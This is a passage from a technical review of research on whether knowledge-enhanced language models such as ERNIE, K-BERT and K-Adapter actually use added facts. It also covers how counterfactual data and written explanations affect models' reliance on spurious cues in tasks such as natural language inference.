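The gains were mostly limited to tasks about entities. On MNLI, ERNIE scored 84.0% and BERT 84.6%. K-BERT made no significant difference on four sets of Chinese reviews and posts. Liu and colleagues say this is because emotional words are enough to judge sentiment.

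Wang and colleagues checked whether K-Adapter's gain came from its extra parameters. An adapter without the knowledge training scored 76.17 on Open Entity, about the same as RoBERTa alone (76.23), so the extra parameters don't explain the fact-trained adapter's 77.53. But they also trained an adapter to predict the grammatical links between words, which involves no facts about entities. It scored 76.89 on Open Entity and 71.96 on TACRED, where the fact-trained adapter scored 71.89. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from further training on text, whether or not that training teaches facts about entities.

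One test of K-Adapter is also relevant to shortcuts. The model completes sentences such as "The native language of Mammootty is", for which RoBERTa's first guess is English and K-Adapter's is Malayalam, the correct answer. A model can sometimes answer such questions from the name alone, for example by assuming that someone with an Italian-sounding name was born in Italy. On one set of questions, K-Adapter led RoBERTa by 29.1% to 27.1%. When questions that are easy to guess from names were removed, it led by 23.0% to 20.1%, so its advantage on this set didn't come from guessing by name. On a second set, however, the same filter shrank its lead from 2.2 to 1.2 points. The larger BERT model, with no added facts, beat K-Adapter on both sets. These results show that K-Adapter recalls facts somewhat better than RoBERTa, but not that it stopped using names as a cue when it lacked the fact.

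### Replacing the facts with random ones

To see whether such gains depend on the facts at all, Fu and colleagues ran their random-fact test on ERNIE, K-BERT and three other systems:

- KnowBERT contains its own entity linker and uses attention to combine vectors from WordNet and Wikipedia with the text.
- LUKE extends RoBERTa by treating Wikipedia entities as extra tokens. Its attention depends on whether each token is a word or an entity.
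- KeBioLM adds vectors for medical and biological concepts to a model for biomedical text.

Across 12 datasets, each system was run five times with aligned facts (the ones that belong to the text) and five times with random ones. ERNIE, K-BERT and LUKE were also tested with Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve). The table shows most of the results. Scores are F1, except for WiC, which tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences and is scored by accuracy.

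| System and dataset | Without knowledge | Aligned | Random | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| ERNIE, TACRED | 66.00 | 63.79 | 63.73 | |
| ERNIE, FewRel | 84.89 | 87.87 | 85.62 | |
| K-BERT, medical names | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| K-BERT, financial names | 86.1 | 87.49 | 87.35 | 87.15 |
| LUKE, SQuAD | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |
| KnowBERT, WiC | | 69.53 | 69.25 | |
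| KeBioLM, disease names | 84.7 | 87.96 | 88.57 | |
| KeBioLM, gene names | 83.8 | 83.99 | 83.25 | |

Except on FewRel, scores with aligned and random facts always differed by less than one point, and they were often slightly higher with random facts. On Open Entity, ERNIE's scores varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points between runs. Five runs of each version are too few to rule out a benefit of about half a point from aligned facts. But both versions beat BERT's published score by about 1.8 points, so most of that gain can't depend on having aligned facts during fine-tuning.

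The comparisons with the original models are less reliable because Fu and colleagues took those scores from earlier publications, so small differences in set-up could account for part of a gain. LUKE is compared with BERT, although it builds on the stronger RoBERTa. On TACRED, both versions of ERNIE scored below BERT. Fu and colleagues suggest that errors in the dataset are the cause.

Another limitation is that they replaced the facts only in fine-tuning and testing. ERNIE, KnowBERT, LUKE and KeBioLM were all pretrained with outside knowledge, so the gains that remained with random facts could come from that pretraining. Zhang and colleagues had found that ERNIE beat BERT on FewRel by 0.9 points even without entity vectors in fine-tuning. K-BERT is a cleaner test because it uses no knowledge base in pretraining, and it also did about as well with random facts as with aligned ones.

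Fu and colleagues also swapped the facts after training, giving a trained ERNIE the same sentences with aligned and then with random entities. On TACRED, more than 99.6% of its answers stayed the same. This is strong evidence that ERNIE hardly used the entities there, although the figure is high partly because the correct answer in nearly 80% of TACRED's examples is that the two entities have no relation. ERNIE may also have learned to disregard entities that don't fit, since 5% of the links in its pretraining were deliberately wrong.

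FewRel is the exception, with aligned facts beating random ones by more than two points. Fu and colleagues report this in an appendix and attribute it to a possible leak. FewRel's sentences were chosen because they express Wikidata facts, and its labels are Wikidata relations. Subtracting one entity's TransE vector from the other's gives approximately the vector of the relation between them, which is the label the model has to predict. Zhang and colleagues write that they removed the facts related to FewRel before pretraining, which should prevent the most direct leak, but the remaining facts about the two entities could still point to the relation.

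The FewRel result shows that ERNIE can use the content of its entity vectors when it helps predict the label, so ERNIE's design can't fully explain its failure on the other datasets. In many cases, the added facts may have contained little that would change the model's answer.

### Facts as noise

Fu and colleagues suggest that random facts might help by acting like data augmentation, where a developer adds altered copies of the training examples so that a model can't simply memorise the originals. In ERNIE's formula, a random entity vector disturbs *h* without giving the model any information, which could have a similar effect.

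Their evidence is the gap between ERNIE's errors on training examples and on held-out ones, a common sign of memorisation. On Open Entity, this gap shrank whether ERNIE was given aligned facts, random facts or noise. They call the hypothesis "perhaps wild" and accept that there may be other explanations. One is that ERNIE's pretraining, which all three versions shared, shrank the gap.

Zhang and colleagues had concluded that added knowledge kept ERNIE from learning the wrong labels in FIGER, a set of two million examples that a program labelled with many errors. On a test set labelled by people, ERNIE raised the share of completely correct answers from 52.0% to 57.2%. Their conclusion is close to the claim that knowledge protects a model from flaws in its training data.

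But K-Adapter's results suggest that facts about entities aren't needed for this. On the same measure, Wang and colleagues' fact adapter raised RoBERTa's score from 56.3% to 59.5%, while their grammar adapter raised it to 61.1%. A random-fact test on FIGER would have addressed the question more directly, but Fu and colleagues did not include FIGER in theirs.

Even if the noise hypothesis is right, it gives little reason to expect fewer shortcuts. Noise makes it harder to memorise a particular example, but the link between "not" and contradiction occurs in thousands of SNLI examples, so a model can still learn it when each example is slightly disturbed. Fu and colleagues' ordinary test sets can't show whether the model relies less on shortcuts.

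### Shorter and more general facts

Fu and colleagues suspected that the models had received too many facts, and that the facts were too complicated. They tested this by appending Wikidata triples to each text and fine-tuning BERT on the result. On both Open Entity and FewRel, the advantage of aligned over random triples generally shrank as the number of triples per entity grew.

Their remedy was to add one short description of each entity, made up of its name, its Wikidata type and a broader concept from WordNet. For a sentence about the death of Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity, they added "(Grumpy Cat cat animal)". WordNet has only about 117,000 concepts, so the same descriptions recur across many entities, and the model has more chances to learn what each one implies.

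| Dataset | BERT | Aligned concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FewRel | 84.89 | 87.34 | 83.43 |
| TACRED | 66.00 | 66.54 | 61.04 |
| Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.47 | 75.09 |

On FewRel, aligned concepts beat random ones by 3.9 points, and the scores hardly varied between runs. About 2.5 points of this gap is a gain over BERT, and the other 1.5 or so is there because random concepts lowered the score below BERT's. Types plausibly help here as in the Dylan example, where knowing that a work is a song narrows down the possible relations.

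The other two results are weaker. On TACRED, scores with random concepts had a standard deviation of 8.8 points, which suggests that training went badly in at least one run. Aligned concepts beat BERT there by only half a point. On Open Entity, the difference between aligned and random concepts was again smaller than the variation between runs. Fu and colleagues also tried the method on ChatGPT with 50 examples from TACRED. ChatGPT answered 46 correctly with the short descriptions, and 44 with either full Wikidata triples or no added knowledge.

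Bhana and van Zyl (2022) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about quantity in *Knowledge Graph Fusion for Language Model Fine-tuning*. They adapted K-BERT to English and found that the inserted facts introduced noise. When they kept this noise low, performance improved significantly on tasks that depend on knowledge, and small amounts of relevant, high-quality knowledge worked best.

### How much of the knowledge reaches the model

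Fu and colleagues left pretraining aside, but Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, examined what ERNIE and K-Adapter had absorbed there. They compared each model's representations of entities with those of the original BERT or RoBERTa. A small network had to reconstruct the new representation of entity *i* from the original representations of that entity and its neighbours in the knowledge base. The central step is a weighted sum:

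*σ*(Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *V* *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ⱼ is the representation of entity *j* after a first transformation, *V* is a learned matrix, and the weights *a*ᵢⱼ sum to one. If reconstructing the new representation of "Adam Smith" requires "Kirkcaldy", the model has probably absorbed the fact that Smith was born there. Hou and colleagues counted a fact as absorbed if its weight exceeded 0.1.

By this measure, both models had absorbed less than 30% of the facts. K-Adapter had absorbed about 11% of places of birth and 17% of "part of" relations, but under 0.01% of dates of birth and death. Repetition did not seem to help, since the number of training sentences that expressed a fact had almost no correlation with its weight (−0.006).

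The threshold may make the overall share look too low. Since the weights for an entity add up to one, at most nine of its facts can exceed 0.1, however much the model has learned. Most facts about an entity like China, which has a very large number of them, will therefore appear to be missing. The threshold can't explain the result for dates, where typical weights were practically zero. The measure also ignores the type of relation, so it can detect that the model associates Smith with Kirkcaldy, but not whether it knows that Kirkcaldy is his birthplace.

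Hou and colleagues checked the measure by repeating the knowledge training with only the facts it marked as absorbed. K-Adapter, trained on about 10% of its original sentences, had an F1 score of 75.95 on Open Entity (75.94 with all the sentences) and 76.59 on FIGER (76.69 with all the sentences), so most of its training material contributed nothing measurable to these tasks. ERNIE kept about 62% of its entity vectors, gained 1.4 points on Open Entity and lost 0.5 on FIGER. Training on the facts marked as unabsorbed gave worse results.

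This is compatible with Fu and colleagues' results, because a model can learn some useful facts in pretraining and still make little use of facts later given to it alongside a sentence.

### Scrambling the knowledge graph

Other systems take a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, as input along with a question. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, trained such systems on the correct ConceptNet graph and then scrambled it. The tasks were two sets of multiple-choice questions, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. The table shows the accuracy of MHGRN, which combines BERT with a neural network that follows chains of relations.

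| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a graph | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Correct graph | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped between links | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| Links attached to other entities | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Relations replaced by a trained program | 55.5% | 67.7% |
| Output of the graph network set to zero | 54.0% | 66.4% |

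On OpenBookQA, MHGRN kept nearly all of its 6-point gain when the graph was wrong or almost empty, and 4.4 points even when the graph network's output was set to zero. The facts available at test time therefore contributed little. Training with a graph must have changed the rest of the model, or had a regularising effect like the one Fu and colleagues propose. By contrast, the WordNet attention model lost most of its gain on the one-word challenge set when Li and Sethy removed WordNet after training.

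CommonsenseQA gives nearly the opposite result. Every simple kind of scrambling removed the whole gain, so MHGRN did depend on the graph there. Raman and colleagues emphasise that their trained program replaced relations with implausible ones and still preserved about half of the gain. But they had trained this program to keep the model's accuracy high, so it could find relations that make no sense to people but have the same effect on the network as the correct ones. This shows that MHGRN doesn't interpret the relations as a person would, but it doesn't show that MHGRN ignores them.

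The two tasks differ much as FewRel differs from the rest of Fu and colleagues' datasets. CommonsenseQA's questions are based on ConceptNet, and FewRel's labels come from Wikidata. In both cases, the content of the knowledge mattered most where the test and the model drew on the same source. A shared source makes the relevant fact more likely to be available, but it may also exaggerate how much the knowledge would help elsewhere.

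MHGRN also shows which chain of relations received the most attention, and developers sometimes present such chains as explanations. Raman and colleagues asked people to rate the chains for 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly. Chains from the correct graph scored about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for relevance to the question and answer. Attention to a plausible fact is therefore poor evidence that a model used that fact instead of a spurious cue.

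### Repeating the test on large language models

Large language models usually receive facts as text in the prompt. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) ran a similar substitution on six of these models, using two sets of questions about knowledge graphs. Such a question can require several linked triples. For example, to say where the composer of "Blowin' in the Wind" was born, a model needs one triple that names Bob Dylan as the composer and another that gives his birthplace.

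Canedo kept the triples needed for the answer and replaced all the others with triples about an unrelated entity. F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by only 0.003. Removing the needed triples instead eliminated most of the graph's benefit.

Canedo's models gained a great deal from facts that led to the answer, but nothing from facts that were only about the right subject. This helps explain the earlier findings, because aligned facts in Fu and colleagues' sense are about the right entity but don't necessarily bear on the question. However, Canedo's experiment tested looking up answers, not whether a model uses a fact instead of a spurious cue in a task such as NLI.

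Canedo also found that prompt wording can distort such comparisons. When the prompt contained no facts, telling the models to answer only from the facts provided reduced the F1 score from 0.299 to 0.035. A researcher who gives this instruction in only one condition may attribute its effect to the facts.

Scrambling the links lowers accuracy in tasks where the links themselves carry the information, even in the same kind of model. In *Cora* and *Citeseer*, for example, which are collections of scientific papers linked by citations, a model can often infer a paper's subject from the papers it is linked to. *LLM as Graph Kernel* (2026) reports that a language model trained to use such links did worse when given irrelevant neighbours than when given only the text. In *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (2025), randomly shuffling the links significantly lowered the accuracy of every method that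 used them, but did not affect a prompt that ignored them.

Noise can still work as well as trained input in some settings. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) examined methods that insert trained vectors into a model's input to improve its reasoning. With models of about 7 billion parameters, replacing all the vectors with random ones left accuracy on a set of maths problems unchanged at 82.9% for one method and lowered it by 1.5 and 1.1 points for two others. These vectors contain no facts about entities, so the comparison is relevant to the noise hypothesis but not to the value of knowledge.

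Two other studies suggest how to make such tests more reliable. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (2025) proposes comparing a system that reads a graph with one that is given a trainable vector instead of the graph. This would separate the value of the graph from that of the extra training. *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) found that re-running the evaluation of one unchanged model changed its score by 1.04 points on a set of questions about a knowledge graph. It therefore counts a difference in answers only if the difference exceeds two points and is statistically significant. Many of the gains reported for ERNIE, K-BERT and K-Adapter were below the two-point threshold, though evaluation on their tasks may be more stable.

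## Training examples and explanations built from knowledge

Developers can also put the knowledge into a model's training data without changing its design. Some use a dictionary to find words the model shouldn't rely on, then hide those words. Others write new examples in which relying on a cue leads to the wrong answer, or train the model to give a reason along with each label.

### Using synonyms to find irrelevant words

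A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews may treat the name "Spielberg" as praise because it appears in many positive reviews. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to find such words without listing them in advance.

They start with the words that most affect the classifier's predictions. BERT classifies a text using the vector of a special token at the start, so they measure how much attention this token gives to each word. They multiply that attention by the model's confidence in its answer, with a minus sign if the answer is "negative", and average the result over all occurrences of the word. If *ā*ₜ is the average for word *t* and *c*ₜ is the number of times it occurs, the word's importance is

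*I*ₜ = log(*ā*ₜ / Σ *ā*) − *λ* / log(1 + *c*ₜ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The second term lowers the scores of rare words, which can get a high average by chance, and *λ* sets the size of this penalty.

In SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the top words included "terrific", "impeccable" and "exhilarating". A good classifier should use these, so the next step removes words that matter in every kind of review. Wang and colleagues run the same classifier on a second collection, such as restaurant reviews, rescale both sets of scores to between 0 and 1, and subtract the second set from the first. "Terrific" drops down the list because it is important in both collections, while "Spielberg" stays near the top.

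"Delicious" can also stay near the top of a list of suspect words for restaurant reviews, because film reviewers rarely use it and the comparison can't distinguish a relevant word that belongs to one subject from an irrelevant one. Wang and colleagues therefore add a knowledge-aware perturbation. They look up close substitutes for each suspect word in WordNet, in DBpedia (a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia) and in a set of word vectors adjusted to place synonyms near each other. They then replace the word with its substitutes in every sentence that contains it and measure the change in accuracy. If accuracy barely changes, they take the word off the list. In one product review, replacing "iPhone" with "ipod" changed the prediction from positive to negative, although the reviewer's opinion was the same.

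This reasoning can fail in both directions. A classifier that correctly uses "delicious" may not recognise a rarer synonym. A classifier that treats every director's name as praise would make the same prediction for "Lee" as for "Spielberg".

Three crowdworkers checked the lists by judging whether each word determined the sentiment of the sentences containing it. The table shows the precision after each step, which is the share of the top 50 words that the crowdworkers considered irrelevant.

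| Reviews | Important words | After comparing collections | After trying synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The synonyms made the largest difference for films and restaurants. They weren't needed for kitchen products, since the classifier's most important words already included brands and objects such as "Cuisinart" and "utensils". Even after all three steps, the crowdworkers thought a classifier should use about two-thirds of the film words. Some of their judgements were debatable, such as marking "recycled" as irrelevant when it is usually a criticism in a film review.

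### Hiding the words

Wang and colleagues then masked the words that the crowdworkers had confirmed, so the final list depended on human judgement as well as the dictionary. Masking these words in training raised accuracy on film reviews from 71.5% to 72.8% for a classifier trained on kitchen reviews, and from 73.1% to 74.1% for one trained on electronics reviews. The accuracy of a classifier trained on film reviews fell from 84.3% to 84.1% on electronics reviews. On kitchen reviews that contained a masked word, accuracy stayed at 99.15%.

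Wang and colleagues also tested their method on a task with a known cue, telling from a biography whether someone is a surgeon or another kind of physician. Earlier researchers had removed nine-tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which made gender a strong cue. The method ranked 9 of the 12 gendered words, such as "she" and "mr.", in its top 50. The table shows the results of masking the identified words.

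| Words masked in | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither training nor test | 94.0% | 99.5% | 5.5 points | 97.5% |
| Test only | 92.3% | 96.4% | 4.1 points | 94.8% |
| Training only | 93.3% | 92.4% | 0.9 points | 92.7% |
| Both | 94.5% | 99.1% | 4.6 points | 97.3% |

Masking in training narrowed the gap mainly by lowering the classifier's accuracy for women, which fell by seven points, although Wang and colleagues present the smaller gap as a gain in fairness. When the words were missing from both training and test, accuracy and the gap hardly changed. The classifier probably used other words that correlate with gender, or had enough relevant evidence without it.

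Ravuru and Srivastava point out a more basic limitation, which is that comparing datasets exposes a cue only if at least one of them lacks it. This is unlikely when the same annotation procedure produced them. For example, "not" would be important in both SNLI and MNLI, so it would be mistaken for a relevant word.

Masking single words also can't remove a cue such as word overlap. For such cues, Ravuru and Srivastava trained the main classifier together with a small model that saw only the cues. They combined the two models' predictions during training, so the main classifier gained little from learning what the small one already predicted. They also gave more weight to examples with unusual combinations of cue and label. BERT's accuracy on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and its accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points.

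### Generating examples from a dictionary

A developer can add examples that teach the model the knowledge it lacks, instead of hiding a cue. SNLI has pairs in which "two men" entails "people", but none in which "two dogs" entails "animals", although WordNet records that dogs are animals. In *AdvEntuRe*, Kang, Khot and colleagues (2018) turned such relations into training examples that any NLI model can use.

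Each rule pairs a replacement with a label. WordNet lists "vehicle" as a broader term for "car", so one rule replaces "car" with "vehicle" and labels the result "entailment". It turns "A man is driving the car" into the hypothesis "A man is driving the vehicle". Other rules use WordNet's synonyms and antonyms, 24,273 paraphrases from the PPDB database, and 12,508 patterns from SICK, an older inference dataset. One handwritten rule inserts "not" and labels the result "contradiction".

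A pair that differs by one word is easy, so Kang and colleagues also combine the rules with existing pairs. If a premise entails a hypothesis, and a rule turns the hypothesis into a new sentence that the hypothesis entails, then the premise also entails the new sentence. For example, "A man is playing soccer" entails "A man is playing a game". A rule that replaces "man" with "person" in the second sentence gives a harder pair, "A man is playing soccer" and "A person is playing a game". If the premise contradicts the hypothesis, its relation to a more general sentence can't be determined, so they discard the combination.

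The rules ignore context, so they produce some wrong labels and odd sentences. In one of the paper's examples, a dirt-bike rider who "catches some air" becomes one who "catches some atmosphere". The table for combining labels can also give wrong labels, because it keeps a neutral pair neutral when the hypothesis becomes more general. For example, the premise "A dog is running" is neutral towards the hypothesis "A poodle is running", but if a rule replaces "poodle" with "dog", the new hypothesis follows from the premise.

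The rules can apply to SNLI in more than 17 million ways. Kang and colleagues generate a fresh sample for each small batch of training data so that the model can't just memorise a few relations. They limit each sample to one generated example per original. The table shows accuracy on the SNLI test set.

| Share of SNLI used in training | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.7% | 60.5% |
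| 10% | 75.0% | 77.1% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| 100% | 84.5% | 84.4% |

The benefit was largest when labelled examples were scarce, as with KIM's use of WordNet in attention. With all the training data, the rules raised accuracy from 74.3% to 79.0% on SciTail, a set of 27,000 pairs based on science questions. Adjusting word vectors to fit the same kinds of resource, instead of generating examples, lowered accuracy on SNLI at every training size.

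It is less clear how much of the gain came from the dictionary's content. Kang and colleagues also trained a network on the existing pairs, without outside knowledge, to write new hypotheses. Its examples helped less than the rules did with 1% or 10% of SNLI, but with 5% they raised accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 2.1 for the full set of rules. With 10% of SciTail, they raised it by 9.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the rules. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from having more varied examples, whatever their source.

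The negation rule was the one most directly related to a known cue. It raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.7% on the 201 SNLI test pairs that contain a negation word, or about 12 more correct answers. But 108 of those pairs are contradictions, and the rule labels every sentence with a new "not" as a contradiction of the original. Combining the rule with neutral pairs does produce some neutral examples containing "not". Without separate scores for each label, it is unclear whether the gain reflects better handling of negation or a greater tendency to answer "contradiction".

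### Human edits that lack variety

A person can supply knowledge by editing an example just enough to change its correct label. The edited version, called a counterfactual example, keeps most of the original's irrelevant features, so those features should no longer predict the label. The edit also shows the model which features matter.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) found that in natural language inference, edited examples improved performance on other datasets, but no more than the same number of ordinary examples did. The edited examples sometimes made models less robust on challenge examples.

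*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses an example to explain why such data can be ineffective. The premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It entails the hypothesis that the two children are eating something. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis, which makes it a contradiction. Every word in the pair except the verb appears once with each label, so a model trained on such pairs learns to rely only on verbs. It may then miss the contradiction when someone changes "two children" to "three children".

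Joshi and He formalize this with a linear model. The label *y* is 1 or −1, and each example has two groups of relevant features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a group of spurious ones, *x*ₛ. In the original data, the average value of every group depends on *y*. An edit reverses the label and moves the edited features to the average of the opposite class. If editors change both relevant groups, only *x*ₛ stays the same when the label changes, and the model learns to give it no weight. If they change only *x*₁, *x*₂ stays the same too, so the model can't distinguish it from *x*ₛ and gives neither any weight. Under simplifying assumptions, Joshi and He calculate that the edits do more harm than good unless the edited features carry at least about 77% of the relevant signal.

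To test this on real data, they sorted crowdworkers' edits to SNLI by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 1,400 examples each time. The table shows accuracy on test examples with each type of edit.

| Trained on | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
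| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on inserted words raised accuracy on that type of edit by more than four points but lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases, the broadest category, lowered accuracy on other types of edit the least. Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed.

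The edits transferred better on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Training on examples with replaced words raised accuracy on all five types of edit that Joshi and He tested. On changed numbers, for example, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 70.8%. But adding more edited examples made the model worse on a different set of questions.

Variety also seems to explain why edits stop helping as a dataset grows. Training on edited SNLI examples gave better results on MNLI than training on ordinary ones only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. Editors tend to repeat the same changes, while more ordinary examples keep adding new relevant features. Stronger pretraining also reduced the benefit. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with edited examples and 59.7% with ordinary ones, but RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited examples and 73.8% with ordinary ones.

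The edits can strengthen the cues they were meant to break. Crowdworkers often added negation to produce a contradiction, so hypotheses with negation words were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the ordinary examples. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary training to 55.7% with edits. On the stress test with "and false is not true", it fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

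### Counterfactuals written by language models

A developer can cheaply have a language model write edits that break the link between a chosen cue and a label. Román Jaimes (2025) did this for SNLI in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*. He first ranked word pairs by how strongly they signalled a label. The score multiplies pointwise mutual information, which Gururangan and colleagues had used for single words, by the logarithm of how often the pair occurs with the label. This favours frequent pairs without letting phrases such as "in the" dominate the list. The top pair for contradiction was "nobody is", which occurred 1,784 times, always with that label.

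OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then rewrote the premise and left the hypothesis unchanged. For example, it added the word "inside" to a premise about two boys on a trampoline, so that the premise contradicted the hypothesis "The boys are outside". Román Jaimes kept an edit only if GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both approved it. Every hypothesis appears once with each of two labels, so the right label can't be determined from the hypothesis alone. This avoids the problem in the crowdworkers' data, where the edits themselves added negation to contradictions.

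The table shows results for ELECTRA-Small, a pretrained model. Consistency is the share of pairs for which the model labelled both the original and the edited version correctly.

| Training | Ordinary SNLI | Originals and edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Then originals and edits | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Then originals and edits, plus other SNLI examples | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

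Training only on the edits and their originals lowered the score on ordinary SNLI by five points. Adding an equal number of other SNLI examples, randomly resampled for each pass through the data, recovered most of the loss without reducing consistency.

Consistency is a better measure than accuracy here, since a model that looks only at the hypothesis must score zero. However, the same procedure produced both the 468 test pairs and the training edits, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle edits made another way. The procedure may also have created a new cue. It turned entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into one or the other, so no pair with a rewritten premise is neutral. A model that learned to recognise GPT-5 mini's style could rule out the neutral label for these pairs, in the test set as well as in training. A test such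 as HANS, which uses different text, would help to settle this.

Other results vary by task and test data. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) let a model make larger changes than the minimum needed. Its examples helped sentiment classifiers more than crowdsourced edits did on most reviews from other sources, but the crowdsourced edits worked better on tests that people had edited. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) generated counterfactuals in several languages, which generally made topic classifiers more robust. They consistently made NLI models less robust in English, although training on several languages at once helped in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

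### Explanations as training data

A counterfactual shows that a change matters but not why, and a written explanation can supply the missing knowledge. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected an explanation for every training pair in SNLI. One pair has the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis that an adult is walking away empty-handed. Its explanation is that holding a stick means using one's hands.

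The 6,325 crowdworkers saw both sentences and the label. They highlighted the words that mattered, then wrote a one-sentence explanation using at least half of them. Some workers used templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues detected these automatically and collected new explanations for 11% of the data. They judged about 10% of a sample of 1,000 final explanations to be wrong or incomplete.

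They argue that a model can't easily produce a correct explanation from a shortcut. To test this, they trained two networks that saw only the hypothesis, one to predict the label and the other to write the explanation. On the same 100 test pairs, the first got 66 labels right. The second got a total score of 6.83 for its explanations, with partial credit for incomplete ones.

The tenfold difference exaggerates how much more explanations depend on the premise, because writing a correct sentence is harder than picking one of three labels, even for a model with all the information. A similar network that saw both sentences got about 50% of its explanations right, compared with 7% without the premise. Correct labels fell less, from about 84% to 66%, which is still good evidence that explanations depend more on the premise than labels do.

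But training on explanations did little to improve label accuracy. A model that predicted the label and then explained it scored 83.96% on SNLI, compared with 84.01% without explanations. Models that wrote the explanation first and chose the label from it scored about 81.7%. On MNLI, without further training, explanations raised accuracy only from 57.0% to 57.2%. When the model chose the right label there, only about 2% of its explanations were correct.

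Explanations can also contain artifacts. A classifier given only the explanation identified the label 96.8% of the time. Some explanations state the label outright, but phrases such as "doesn't mean" also indicate it. A model could therefore predict "neutral" from a cue in the hypothesis, write an explanation in the usual style for that label, and then infer the label from that explanation.

### Explanations against planted cues

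Larger models can write better explanations, and Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, tested whether this makes them less reliant on shortcuts. They mainly used the largest version of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters. One copy learned to give only the answer, and another to write an explanation followed by the answer. There were four tasks:

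- CREAK asks whether a claim is true, such as that its crack sets the Liberty Bell apart from other bells.
- e-SNLI asks only whether the premise entails the hypothesis.
- ComVE asks which of two sentences makes more sense, for example whether someone puts on a snowsuit or a swimsuit before jumping into a pool.
- SBIC asks whether a social media post is offensive.

To plant a cue, Ludan and colleagues selected 500 training examples that had one label and the cue, and 500 that had the other label and no cue, so the cue predicted the label perfectly in training. They did not select the 500 test examples this way. The cues included a text longer than the median, a first verb in the present tense and a plural first noun. Another cue, which people would find hard to notice, was which of two clusters a text fell into when an algorithm grouped the texts by their vectors.

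The table gives accuracy without a planted cue and average accuracy with one. The last two columns show the correlation between the cue and the model's answers on the test set, where 1 means the answers follow the cue exactly and 0 means no relation.

| Task | No cue, answer only | No cue, with explanation | Cue, answer only | Cue, with explanation | Correlation, answer only | Correlation, with explanation |
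|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| e-SNLI | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| ComVE | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| SBIC | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Explanations reduced the correlation on every task, which is direct evidence that the model relied less on the cue. They improved accuracy most where the answer-only model had relied heavily on the cue. But when text length was the cue for offensive posts, explanations raised accuracy only from 50.4% to 53.4%, which is hardly better than guessing.

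Unlike inoculation prompting, this method doesn't require the developer to name the cue. Its main weakness is that it may help only with very strong cues. On e-SNLI, Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of the cluster cue and found that explanations improved accuracy only when the cue's correlation with the label was above about 0.8. If two labels are equally common and the cue is present in half the examples, this means the cue predicts the label correctly more than 90% of the time. Many of SNLI's natural cues are much weaker or appear in few examples.

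Smaller models also benefited less from explanations. With a planted cue, explanations raised average accuracy by 1.8 points for the smallest GPT-3, which has 2.7 billion parameters, and by 6.9 points for the largest. Without a cue, they lowered the smallest model's average accuracy by 13.2 points, probably because it wrote poor explanations and then relied on them.

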